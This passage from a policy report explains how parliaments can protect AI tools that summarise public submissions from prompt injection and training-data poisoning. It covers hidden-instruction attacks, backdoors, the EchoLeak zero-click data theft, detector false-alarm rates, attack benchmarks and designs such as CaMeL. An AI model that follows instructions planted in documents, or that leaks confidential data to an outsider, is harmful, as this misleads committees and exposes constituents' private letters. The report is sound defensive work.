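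DFRLab could not test whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had learned from these pages, because its training data end in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed. Instead, DFRLab gave the model the first sentence of older articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The Common Crawl archive had copied that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Many articles from a pro-Chinese network were never archived, because they load through scripts that Common Crawl's crawler does not run.

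DFRLab's tests indicate that the archive contains propaganda and that one model memorised some of it. This is narrower than DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". A model that can reproduce the RT article may still answer correctly when asked whether the laboratories existed.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a study with the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. According to DFRLab, the study found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The number of documents needed did not rise with the size of the model or of its training data. The documents created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. In this case, a particular phrase made the models produce gibberish.

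Drop Site mentioned the study in its article about Clock Tower X, which has published hundreds of blog posts. The study doesn't support the conclusion that Parscale has already passed the threshold for changing what chatbots say about Israel. Its trigger phrase was in effect a data void, so rare in the training data that the 250 documents were almost the only evidence the model had of what should follow it. People have written about American policy towards Israel from every side for decades, and a few hundred new pages would have to compete with all of that. A change in a chatbot's answers would also have to show up however a user worded the question, while a backdoor has to respond to only one phrase. Developers then train their models further on how to answer contested questions, which might weaken the effect again.

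Obscure policy subjects fall somewhere in between. DFRLab is concerned about the laboratory story partly because there is little non-Russian reporting on it. The number of documents needed to shift a model's answers on such a subject is unknown, and the backdoor study was not designed to measure it.

The study is more directly relevant to a legislature that trains its own model. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, a parliament cannot protect itself by diluting the bad text with clean text. A few hundred documents is also a small number for a body that invites submissions. The Australian Senate's inquiry into climate misinformation published 243 submissions, and campaigns have sent other public bodies thousands of letters. Applying the study to parliaments is an extrapolation, because the study's models were trained from scratch, while a parliament would more likely adjust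 a finished model with its own texts.

The simplest precaution is to train the model only on text that outsiders cannot write, such as laws and official papers, and to make submissions and letters available only through a search tool, from which staff can delete a bad document. The parliament should also record which documents went into each version of the model and keep the previous version in case it needs to go back.

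Adjusting an open model does not remove what its developer trained it on. DFRLab considers open models and those from small developers the most exposed, because their developers rely more on public archives and often filter them less carefully. It expects the effects to be worse in languages other than English, which have less good text to outweigh propaganda. A parliament that works in a small language and wants a locally built model should therefore ask the developer which archives it used and how it filtered them.

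## Filters and training that help models ignore planted instructions

A parliament has little influence over a commercial model's training data, but it can screen documents before the model reads them and choose a model that is better at ignoring instructions inside them. In the pesticide inquiry, software could remove the trade association's white sentence, mark it as outside text or flag it for the clerk. If the software missed the sentence, the model could still ignore it and do what the clerk asked.

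### Cleaning documents

Cleaning a submission gives the model only the words that a sighted reader sees. The software turns each page into an image, and only the text that OCR reads from the image goes into the prompt. This removes white type, text beneath pictures and comments in the file's properties, because none of them show on the page. A less drastic version keeps the ordinary conversion and compares it with the OCR text, as Lin recommends, so that the clerk can see what somebody hid.

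OCR misreads poor scans and scrambles tables, even in honest documents. A misplaced decimal point in a table of field trials could mislead the committee as badly as a lobbyist could. OCR also loses the image descriptions that authors write for blind readers, which may be the only text explaining a chart.

Cleaning cannot remove an instruction in ordinary type on page 58 of an annex, and it has nothing to remove when people type their answers into a web form. In the Spanish municipal test by Cisneros-González and colleagues, visible instructions succeeded more often than hidden ones. Comparing the two versions of a document is still worth the small effort, because a hidden command is hard to explain away once a clerk finds it.

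### Marking outside text as data

A tool can also mark which parts of the prompt came from outsiders. It puts tags around each submission, or markers throughout it, and the model's standing instructions are to treat the marked text only as material to summarise. Microsoft found that such marking makes injection harder, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

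The markers influence the model, but it can still disregard them. They can also cause mistakes on legitimate files, and in the Spanish test they roughly doubled the share that the assistant mishandled.

Marking also requires the software to identify where the outside text begins. When a clerk pastes a submission into a chatbot below a request, the model receives both as the clerk's own message. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists pasted text in user messages among the differences from the previous model that may require changes to prompts or surrounding software. Legislative staff often paste documents into chatbots, so a parliament should test that case separately.

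### Detectors and the base-rate problem

A detector is a text classifier that scores each submission's resemblance to an injection before the submission reaches the model. It flags every submission that scores above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of injections that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless submissions that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

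Suppose a consultation draws 10,000 submissions, of which five carry injections, and the detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag

0.99 × 5 ≈ 5 injections and 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100 harmless submissions.

Fewer than one in twenty of the detector's flags would be correct, even when it works exactly as specified. Harmless submissions outnumber injections by about 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

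In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a detector with this problem in mind. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 texts, about half of them attacks, and tested it on about 24,000 texts from other sources. They then adjusted the threshold to reach several low false positive rates. The table applies their results to the same 10,000 submissions.

| False positive rate | True positive rate | Injections caught, out of 5 (average) | False alarms |
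|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 4.7 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 4.4 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 2.4 | 5 |

The other detectors in the comparison did far worse. Meta's PromptGuard caught 12.8% of the attacks at a false positive rate of about 1%, although Meta had reported 71% on its own test. A supplier's test results evidently don't reliably predict how its detector will perform on other people's documents.

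That applies to PromptShield too. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds using the test data, which they acknowledge they should not have done, and this probably made the results look slightly better. All the training texts were in English. The harmless test texts were chatbot questions, short writing tasks and programming problems, which do not much resemble a sixty-page submission from a farmers' union. The researchers also left out attacks that a computer refines automatically.

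A simple list of forbidden phrases is weaker still because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways, as David C points out. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) reports that adaptive attackers have defeated most published defences, including twelve that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich bypassed with success rates above 90%.

### What a legislature owes people it flags by mistake

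A hundred false alarms are manageable if someone reads each flagged submission. At five minutes each, 105 submissions take about nine hours, compared with more than 800 hours for all 10,000. But if the software discards flagged submissions automatically, a hundred people have their views ignored and never find out.

Patil tested part of a defence for government chatbots in a simulation. The system wrongly reacted to 13.8% of harmless messages, but the "effective" rate was 2.9%, which counts messages it blocked and leaves out those it only flagged as doubtful. At the same rates, it would block about 290 of 10,000 genuine submissions and flag roughly another 1,090. The lower figure is fair only if a parliament has the staff to review the flagged submissions.

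At a minimum, a person should read any submission the filter removes. If that reader finds nothing wrong, staff should restore the submission to the summary and the counts, on the same terms as the rest, before members receive them. If staff leave any part out, they should tell the sender why and give them a chance to answer. They should also keep the original so that a filter's mistake doesn't erase anyone's evidence from the record.

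False alarms will probably affect some senders more than others. Detectors look for text that resembles a command, and angry citizens often write in commands. "Ignore what the minister told you last week" is a normal thing to write to a committee. A computer scientist who quotes an injection in evidence to an inquiry on AI would very likely trigger a false alarm, while a lobbyist's polished prose would not. A parliament could check for this by running the detector on submissions to past inquiries and comparing the false alarms by language and type of sender.

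Even a correct flag does not prove the sender meant harm, because the instruction may have come with a campaign's template. In the worked example, automatic letters accusing everyone flagged would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers also train models to weigh instructions by their source. The developer's standing instructions usually rank highest, followed by the user's requests, while text in documents and web pages should have no authority of its own. Developers include training prompts in which a document contradicts the user, and reward answers that stick to the user's task. After this training, an instruction should affect the model's output much less when it appears in a submission than when a clerk types it.

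Most legislatures will get this defence without asking, because it needs no extra software and raises no false alarms about citizens. But it is a learned tendency, and unfamiliar wording can defeat it. A model also cannot ignore every instruction in a document. If a clerk attaches the committee's style guide and asks for a briefing that follows it, the model has to recognise that it should follow the guide's instructions but not the association's.

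### How well recent models resist

The most informative public figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which built it with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models, in 37 scenarios. Each attack tries to make an agent do serious damage, for instance by leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance after k attempts would be

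1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The last column shows this calculation for 15 attempts, using the rounded rate for one.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The measured rates grow a little more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because a model resists nearly every attempt in some scenarios and fails repeatedly in others. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

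Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparison and has a stake in the results. The test conditions also differed somewhat between companies. The Claude models ran without their special protections against injection, but with general safety filters that handed some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not include protections. Anthropic left out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because the attacks were partly tailored to those models.

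*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The figures come from OpenAI's safety document *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October. The second figure is the relevant one for submissions, and it means that about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded. This rate cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.1% because the two companies used different attacks and tasks.

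Models were already hard to compare in June 2026, when VentureBeat reviewed the developers' safety documents. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks and nothing on repeated attempts. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, so a legislature using Gemini had to rely on its own tests or those of others.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes easier for models to resist over time as developers learn from it. In July, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate for the same model was 4.8% in September, after Anthropic's report had added nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks and other conditions had changed.

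Adaptive attackers succeed even more often. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 57% of all attempts and at least once in 38 scenarios. Anthropic's injection detectors cut the share of successful attempts to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Without these detectors, every success came when a filter had passed the request to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A parliament should therefore test the product it is buying, since a model other than the advertised one may answer some of its requests.

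Anthropic considers this test far harsher than real conditions, because real attackers do not know exactly what system they face and repeated attempts may give them away. Both reasons are weaker for a legislature, because a lobbyist can rehearse privately on the chatbot that the staff use, and the committee would see only the final attempt.

Other recent models show a similar pattern, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models matter too, because offices are likely to use them to sort thousands of letters. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which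 Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

Resistance to planted instructions has improved a great deal in a short time. In an earlier Gray Swan test, very strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 92%. A parliament that still runs a model from that period or earlier does not benefit from this improvement until it upgrades. The UK government, for example, built Parlex on GPT-4o.

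### Whether anyone can fix the problem completely

Prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, according to an NCSC post by David C. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page. Programmers can reliably prevent this by keeping commands and data apart, but an LLM does not separate them. David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and the damage of attacks, and to distrust claims that a product can stop them. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool for it.

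OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Published disagreement is mild. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Pete Luban of the security firm AttackIQ, who takes the advice seriously but thinks developers can still learn from defences against SQL injection.

The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 is more optimistic. No attack succeeded against the model in 129 browser scenarios when it ran with Anthropic's protections. That result is impressive, but zero successes in 129 independent trials are statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. Fable 5, a model from the same summer, failed once in a later set of 110 scenarios, even with Anthropic's strongest protections.

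Willison (2025), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough. He writes that no database would be safe if protection against SQL injection were only 99% effective. When somebody finds a mistake in that protection, he adds, a programmer can fix it and return to 100%.

The argument is strongest for agents that can send email or open confidential files, where a single successful attack may do lasting damage. Restricting what such an agent is allowed to do protects more dependably than improving the filter. For a tool that only summarises evidence, a filter that works 99% of the time is worth having, provided that the clerk treats the summary as fallible. It would stop most crude attempts and force a lobbyist to put more effort into the rest.

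### False text with no instruction to find

All four methods deal with text meant to direct the model, but a lobbyist can mislead it without such text. For example, the association wrote in its report that a pesticide ban would cut rapeseed yields by 40%, when the field trials showed 8%. Cleaning keeps the figure because it is visible. Marking labels it as material to summarise, so the model still summarises it. Even a detector that caught every injection would let the figure through, because it isn't an injection. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help either, because nothing in the report contradicts the clerk's request.

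The tests by Watson and colleagues and by Cisneros-González and colleagues fit this reasoning, because planted false statements got past Claude and the Spanish filter more often than plain commands did. The low rates in the 2026 system cards are not reassuring here, because Gray Swan's benchmark counts leaked data and unwanted payments, not figures that are wrong by a factor of five.

The clerk needs to know what the association claims, including the parts that are wrong, so training a model to distrust outside claims would not solve the problem. A filter for slanted text would be worse, because nearly all evidence from interested parties is slanted, and a committee invites it for that reason. On its own, the summarising model can at most attribute the claim, by writing "the association estimates a loss of 40%" instead of "the ban would cut yields by 40%". Deciding whether the estimate is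 right takes other evidence, such as the field trials, and somebody who knows to look for it.

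## System designs that limit what a manipulated model can do

Suppose a planted instruction gets past the filters and the model follows it. What happens next depends on what the model can read and what it can do. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds and H is the harm the model can then cause, the expected harm is

p × H.

Filters and training lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but a patient attacker can raise it again by rewording the text and retrying. The harm a successful attack can do depends on the system around the model, so rewording the text does not change it.

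### Private data, outside text and a way out

A manipulated tool that only summarises the pesticide submissions can do little more than mislead the clerk. If the same tool can also search members' mail and send messages, a sentence in one submission could make it send confidential letters to a stranger. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

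A tool's ability to send data out is easy to overlook because it doesn't require an email function. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) treats fetching a web page as an action with outside effects, since the request goes to an address that an attacker may have chosen. If an aide gives a chatbot with web access a committee's confidential draft and a lobbyist's paper in the same conversation, the chatbot could therefore have all three properties: access to confidential data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out.

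### EchoLeak and the flaws that followed

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in M365 Copilot that could have let an outsider steal sensitive data from an organisation by sending one email. The recipient did not have to click anything, and the researchers called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic analysis, explains that the attacker needed no account at the organisation, while Copilot could read every email and file that its user could. Microsoft's existing detector and other filters did not stop the attack.

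The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and said that no customers were affected and that it had no evidence of exploitation, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*.

In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed a similar flaw, SearchLeak, which could have exposed a Copilot user's emails, calendar and files after a single click on a link. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no sign of malicious use. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a database entry with AI-generated text, describes the flaw as "directly causing harm" but names no victim. A second entry, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data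 via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), records another similar flaw found by Varonis, which Microsoft patched in August.

On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click flaws in M365 Copilot. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in 2025. Each flaw let attackers extract data through a different Copilot feature, so every feature Microsoft adds may need its own protection. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has patched all three and that Cato knows of no affected customers. Cato had reported all three by 20 August, and the last patch came on 15 November, at least 87 days later.

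All of these are researchers' demonstrations, and nobody has reported a theft from a legislature by this route. Legislatures are still unusually exposed, because members publish their email addresses so that strangers can write to them, and the same mailboxes hold constituents' private problems and colleagues' negotiating positions. The US House and the UK Parliament have both begun giving staff M365 Copilot. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the House made Copilot available, but any office that had connected Copilot to its mail by August 2026 was using it while the three ReLeak flaws were open. Copilot Chat, which does not search mail, would have exposed much less.

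### At most two of the three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes text from people nobody has reason to trust.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

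A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty prompt. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person should approve what the agent does. Property C is broader than Willison's "way out" because it also covers actions inside the organisation, such as deleting a file or altering a stored amendment.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. One option is to drop A by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders. That might work for a company, but a member of parliament has to read letters from strangers, and a trusted colleague may forward a lobbyist's document. Dropping B makes sense for a research tool that browses the web without access to internal files. For a member's mailbox, the practical choice is to drop C, so the assistant can read and draft email but only a person can send it.

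The rule is easy to check, which helps an office with no security specialist, but it covers only the most serious damage. Meta lists misinformation in the agent's answer among the lesser outcomes the rule does not prevent, and a lobbyist may want to misinform a committee in just this way.

### Fixing the plan before reading

An ordinary agent decides its next step after each thing it reads, so a planted sentence can change that step. In a plan-then-execute design, the model first writes the full list of actions from the user's request alone. Software then carries out those actions and refuses any others. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) stresses that the agent finishes its plan before it takes in any outside text.

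Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to email Friday's hearing schedule to the committee chair. The assistant first commits to a plan to read Friday's calendar and then email the chair. A sentence planted in a calendar entry cannot add another email or change the recipient. It can still change the content of the email, so the chair might receive the wrong time for a hostile witness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example.

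The design also needs a request specific enough to plan from. If the clerk says "deal with whatever the witnesses are asking for", the model cannot write the plan until it has read the witnesses' emails. The design treats all of the user's request as trusted, so if a clerk pastes a submission into the request, that outside text reaches the planning stage.

### One model plans and another reads

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a second model and a set of checks. The clerk might ask it to find the meeting date that a farmers' union proposes in a letter and send that date to the chair.

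1. A planning model sees the clerk's request, but not the letter, and writes a short computer program for the task.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. When it reaches the letter, it passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer, such as "14 March".
3. The interpreter stores the answer with a label recording that it came from the union's letter. The planning model never sees the answer.
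4. Before each action, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy. The policy might say, for instance, that text from a member's mail may go only to that member's staff.

The two models alone would not be enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that planted text cannot add an action to a fixed plan but can make the reading model give a wrong answer. If that answer quotes confidential notes and the plan already includes sending a reply, the notes go out with the reply. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the policy checks switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one of the models, compared with none when the checks were on.

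Labels can also miss information that a decision reveals. For example, an assistant might send a witness one of two standard replies, depending on whether the committee's draft report criticises the witness's company. The choice of reply reveals whether it does, even though neither reply quotes the draft. A strict version of CaMeL also tracks such decisions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of commands. They succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 23.1% against the normal version of CaMeL and never against the strict version.

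The same study warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real organisations, and this would probably be true of a legislature. A constituent's letter should normally stay in the member's office, but the member may need to send it to a minister to get the problem solved. The policy would have to allow this and still stop a planted instruction from sending the letter elsewhere.

### The cost in completed tasks

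Published accounts disagree about how much this protection reduces CaMeL's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to an undefended agent's. Later tests found a large drop in performance. Most used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work with email, chat, banking and travel bookings. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59.

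Xu and colleagues ran the largest comparison, which covered 15 open models, 13 of them small. Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT are other defences in which the agent's own model writes a policy or plan that software then enforces.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
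| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but models using it failed more than half of the tasks they could do undefended. Small models often write programs that do not run, which happened in 68% of one model's attempts. The other three defences failed more dangerously, because a badly written policy may permit an attack.

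CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, uses software rather than the model to derive its security rules from the descriptions of the tools. It allows an action only if the user's request states whom or what the action affects, so the clerk would have to name the chair before the assistant could write to the chair. CapLite was safer and cheaper than CaMeL, but it still completed fewer than a third of the tasks.

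The conflicting results may come from differences in models and set-up. Developers had mainly tested CaMeL with large hosted models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that the planning model must know the format of each tool's output in advance, since it writes the program before seeing any output. Adding these formats to the tool descriptions was necessary to get reasonable results. A parliament could do the same for its calendar or its database of bills.

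None of these benchmarks tests committee work, and much of the loss may not apply to it. A general assistant has to plan each new task, but summarizing evidence takes the same steps in every inquiry, so developers can write those steps once in ordinary code instead of having a model plan them.

### Fixed answers and human approval

Software can also restrict what the reading model returns. In the design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each document and gives an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Software rejects anything else and combines the answers. An instruction planted in a document can falsify the answer for that document, but it never reaches the copies that read the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this design for screening job applications, which, like submissions to a legislature, come from strangers with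 an interest in the result.

A simpler version lets a model choose only from a list of approved actions. If the inbox agent that the UK Parliament piloted could only pick a folder and a reply template, a planted instruction could make it misfile a letter or choose the wrong standard reply, but could not make it write a new message or open another file.

Where an agent needs more freedom, a person can approve each action before it takes effect, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. A clerk who has approved 300 harmless acknowledgements will probably not read the next one closely. Approval should therefore be required only for the few actions that matter, and the screen should show the full message and the real recipient rather than the model's description of them.

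Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and drafts a reply. A person can stop the reply, but this "does not undo the sensitive read" or close other routes by which the data might leave. The guide recommends limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send.

### Redesigning a committee assistant

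If the committee's assistant read all four hundred pesticide submissions, searched members' mail for related letters, and emailed the members a briefing, it would have all three of Meta's properties. If a submission contained an instruction to look up how members intend to vote and send the answer to an outside address, the assistant would have the access and the means to carry it out.

The redesign first splits the assistant into two tools that share no session. The submissions tool cannot open mail, browse the web or send anything. It gives each submission to a separate copy of the model, which records on a form whether the submission supports or opposes the ban, which themes it raises from a list the clerk has approved, and whether it contains new data. Ordinary code checks the forms and counts the answers.

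If m of the n submissions carry planted instructions, they can change the share of any answer by at most m/n. One planted submission in four hundred can move the count against the ban by

1 / 400 = 0.25 percentage points.

Twenty could move it by five points, so the limit is weaker against an association with many allies.

The mail tool needs just as much care. A mailbox contains both strangers' text and private data, so the tool has properties A and B even before anyone connects it to the submissions. It must therefore have no way to send messages, change files or contact outside addresses. Each member's staff use it only on that member's mail, and it shows its answers as plain text with no active content.

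A person combines the two results and sends the briefing. If staff want to automate delivery, a fixed program can send the approved text to the committee's own address list, which no model can edit. Staff should not paste the submissions summary into the mail tool, because a summary of outside text may include instructions planted in that text.

The instruction to find out how members will vote now fails even if the model follows it completely. The model that reads it cannot access the mail, and no tool that can access the mail can send anything.

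The clerk can no longer ask one question about both the submissions and the mail, and four hundred separate readings take more computing than a few large batches. The form also leaves out any argument that is not on the approved list, much as Consult rarely assigned responses to "Other".

### A slanted summary

Members need to know why witnesses oppose the ban as well as how many do, and a form with fixed answers captures little of their reasoning. If a second model writes the briefing from the completed forms alone, it never sees the submitters' words, but the briefing will lack detail. If the model reads the submissions, it can explain the arguments well, but a planted sentence can again make it change "several witnesses" to "most witnesses".

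The association's false figure is a problem in both versions. A field for the expected yield loss would accept 40% as readily as 8%, because software can check whether an answer is a number but not whether it is correct.

The security benchmarks mostly omit this problem. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 test cases in which the attacker only wanted a particular sentence in the final answer, and they state that CapLite does not defend against such attacks. CapLite's perfect score means that no planted text triggered an unauthorised action, so a committee using a system with the same score could still receive a misleading briefing.

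The redesign gives the clerk a way to check part of the briefing. Code produced the counts in the table without using the prose, so if the briefing says that most witnesses want a longer transition and the table shows 90 out of 400, the clerk can see the conflict in seconds. The clerk has no such check on which arguments the model put first or how favorably it described them.

### Hosted tools, in-house platforms and local models

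How much of this a parliament can build depends on who runs the software. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of choices for governments. They can pay a supplier for each use, rent a private copy of a model, connect a bought model to their own records, or adapt an open model. The table groups these into three options for a parliament. Its entries are partly inferred from how such systems work. The options overlap because an in-house platform can include local models, as the European Parliament's is meant to.

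| | Hosted assistant | In-house platform using a supplier's model | Open model on the parliament's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives the text** | The supplier | The parliament and the supplier | The parliament |
| **Who decides what the model can reach** | The parliament, within the settings on offer | The parliament | The parliament |
| **Who can separate reading from acting** | The supplier | The parliament | The parliament, though small models plan badly |
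| **Who closes the ways out** | Mostly the supplier | The parliament, except for the link to the supplier | The parliament, which can disconnect the machine from the internet |
| **Who fixes a new flaw** | The supplier, for all customers at once | Each for its own part | The parliament |
| **Can planted text slant a summary?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A hosted assistant needs the least work from a legislature. Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaws on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But they had to wait for the fix and could not rebuild Copilot so that one model reads strangers' emails and another takes actions. A parliament can still limit what a future flaw would expose by letting Copilot index less content, as Varonis recommends. That could mean leaving committee drafts and casework mailboxes disconnected. Under OpenAI's guide, the customer is likewise responsible for deciding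 what data an agent may reach and when a person must approve its actions, even when the supplier runs everything else.

An in-house platform is the easiest place to build the redesigned assistant, because the parliament's developers control which documents and tools each model gets. They do not need to train a model, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this kind of protection as well suited to organisations that cannot retrain the models they use. A private copy of a bought model is also less likely to change version unexpectedly, according to Lu and colleagues, so the parliament can test the same model its staff will use. However, the parliament then has to maintain the software, and a mistake in its permission rules could be as serious as one of Microsoft's.

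IPU's *Ethical principles* sensibly advises parliaments to let AI tools reach only the data authorised for their purpose. It also suggests running open models locally, but is too optimistic in describing this as "offering full control over security, data management and integrity". Local hosting keeps the text away from a supplier, but a local agent that reads submissions, searches mail and sends messages has the same dangerous combination of abilities as Copilot. Disconnecting the machine from the internet removes most ways for data to leave, but if the agent can still send email, data can leave in an ordinary-looking message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns of this problem with similar restrictions.

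A larger local model will not necessarily be harder to manipulate. In tests by Xu and colleagues, undefended agents using larger models from the same family followed planted instructions more often. Small models, however, struggle to write the programs that CaMeL needs. The committee's submissions tool avoids this problem because its developers have already written the steps and the model only fills in a form. A small local model may do this well enough, but to check, the parliament would have to compare its forms with ones that clerks completed for a past inquiry.

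## Rules and procedures for submissions, staff and suppliers

A committee can make manipulation harder without changing its software, by deciding which documents it accepts, how staff read them and what happens when something goes wrong. The call for evidence, the notice that invites submissions, is the easiest place to start because the committee writes a new one for every inquiry.

### What the committee accepts

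In the pesticide inquiry, the committee could ask people to type their main argument into a web form with a limit of 3,000 words. Plain text leaves no way to hide an instruction in white type, behind a picture or in file properties. Submitters could still attach PDFs with charts and field data, but staff would read these themselves and keep them out of the AI tool. An instruction on page 58 of an annex would then never reach the model. Someone could still type an instruction into the form, and the tool would miss any evidence that appears only in an annex. The committee would also have to keep accepting letters from people who cannot use the form.

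Identity checks address submissions attributed to people who did not write them. In 2024 Revesz, then head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations, described the checks on public comments to US agencies. Regulations.gov used reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. A deduplication tool had cut one agency's 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. Neither check shows whether the named sender wrote the comment. Officials from many agencies were meeting to share advice on that problem.

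A committee could email each named sender and ask for confirmation. Suppose 1,000 people wrote to the inquiry and a campaign added 600 letters in other people's names. If the check stops 95% of the false letters, but 20% of the genuine writers never click the link, the false share falls from

600 / 1,600 ≈ 38% to 30 / 830 ≈ 4%.

The committee also loses 200 genuine submissions, probably disproportionately from people who rarely check their email. These numbers are invented. A campaign that controls the email addresses it supplies would easily pass the check. Staff could reduce the loss by still reading unconfirmed submissions for their arguments but leaving them out of the counts.

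Stricter checks, such as requiring a copy of a passport, would stop more false letters but would also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A farm worker who describes unsafe spraying could lose her job if her employer learned that she wrote the submission. The committee can let one clerk hold her name, publish the evidence without it and keep it out of the AI tool's prompt. If she won't give her name, staff can treat her account as a lead and look for confirmation elsewhere.

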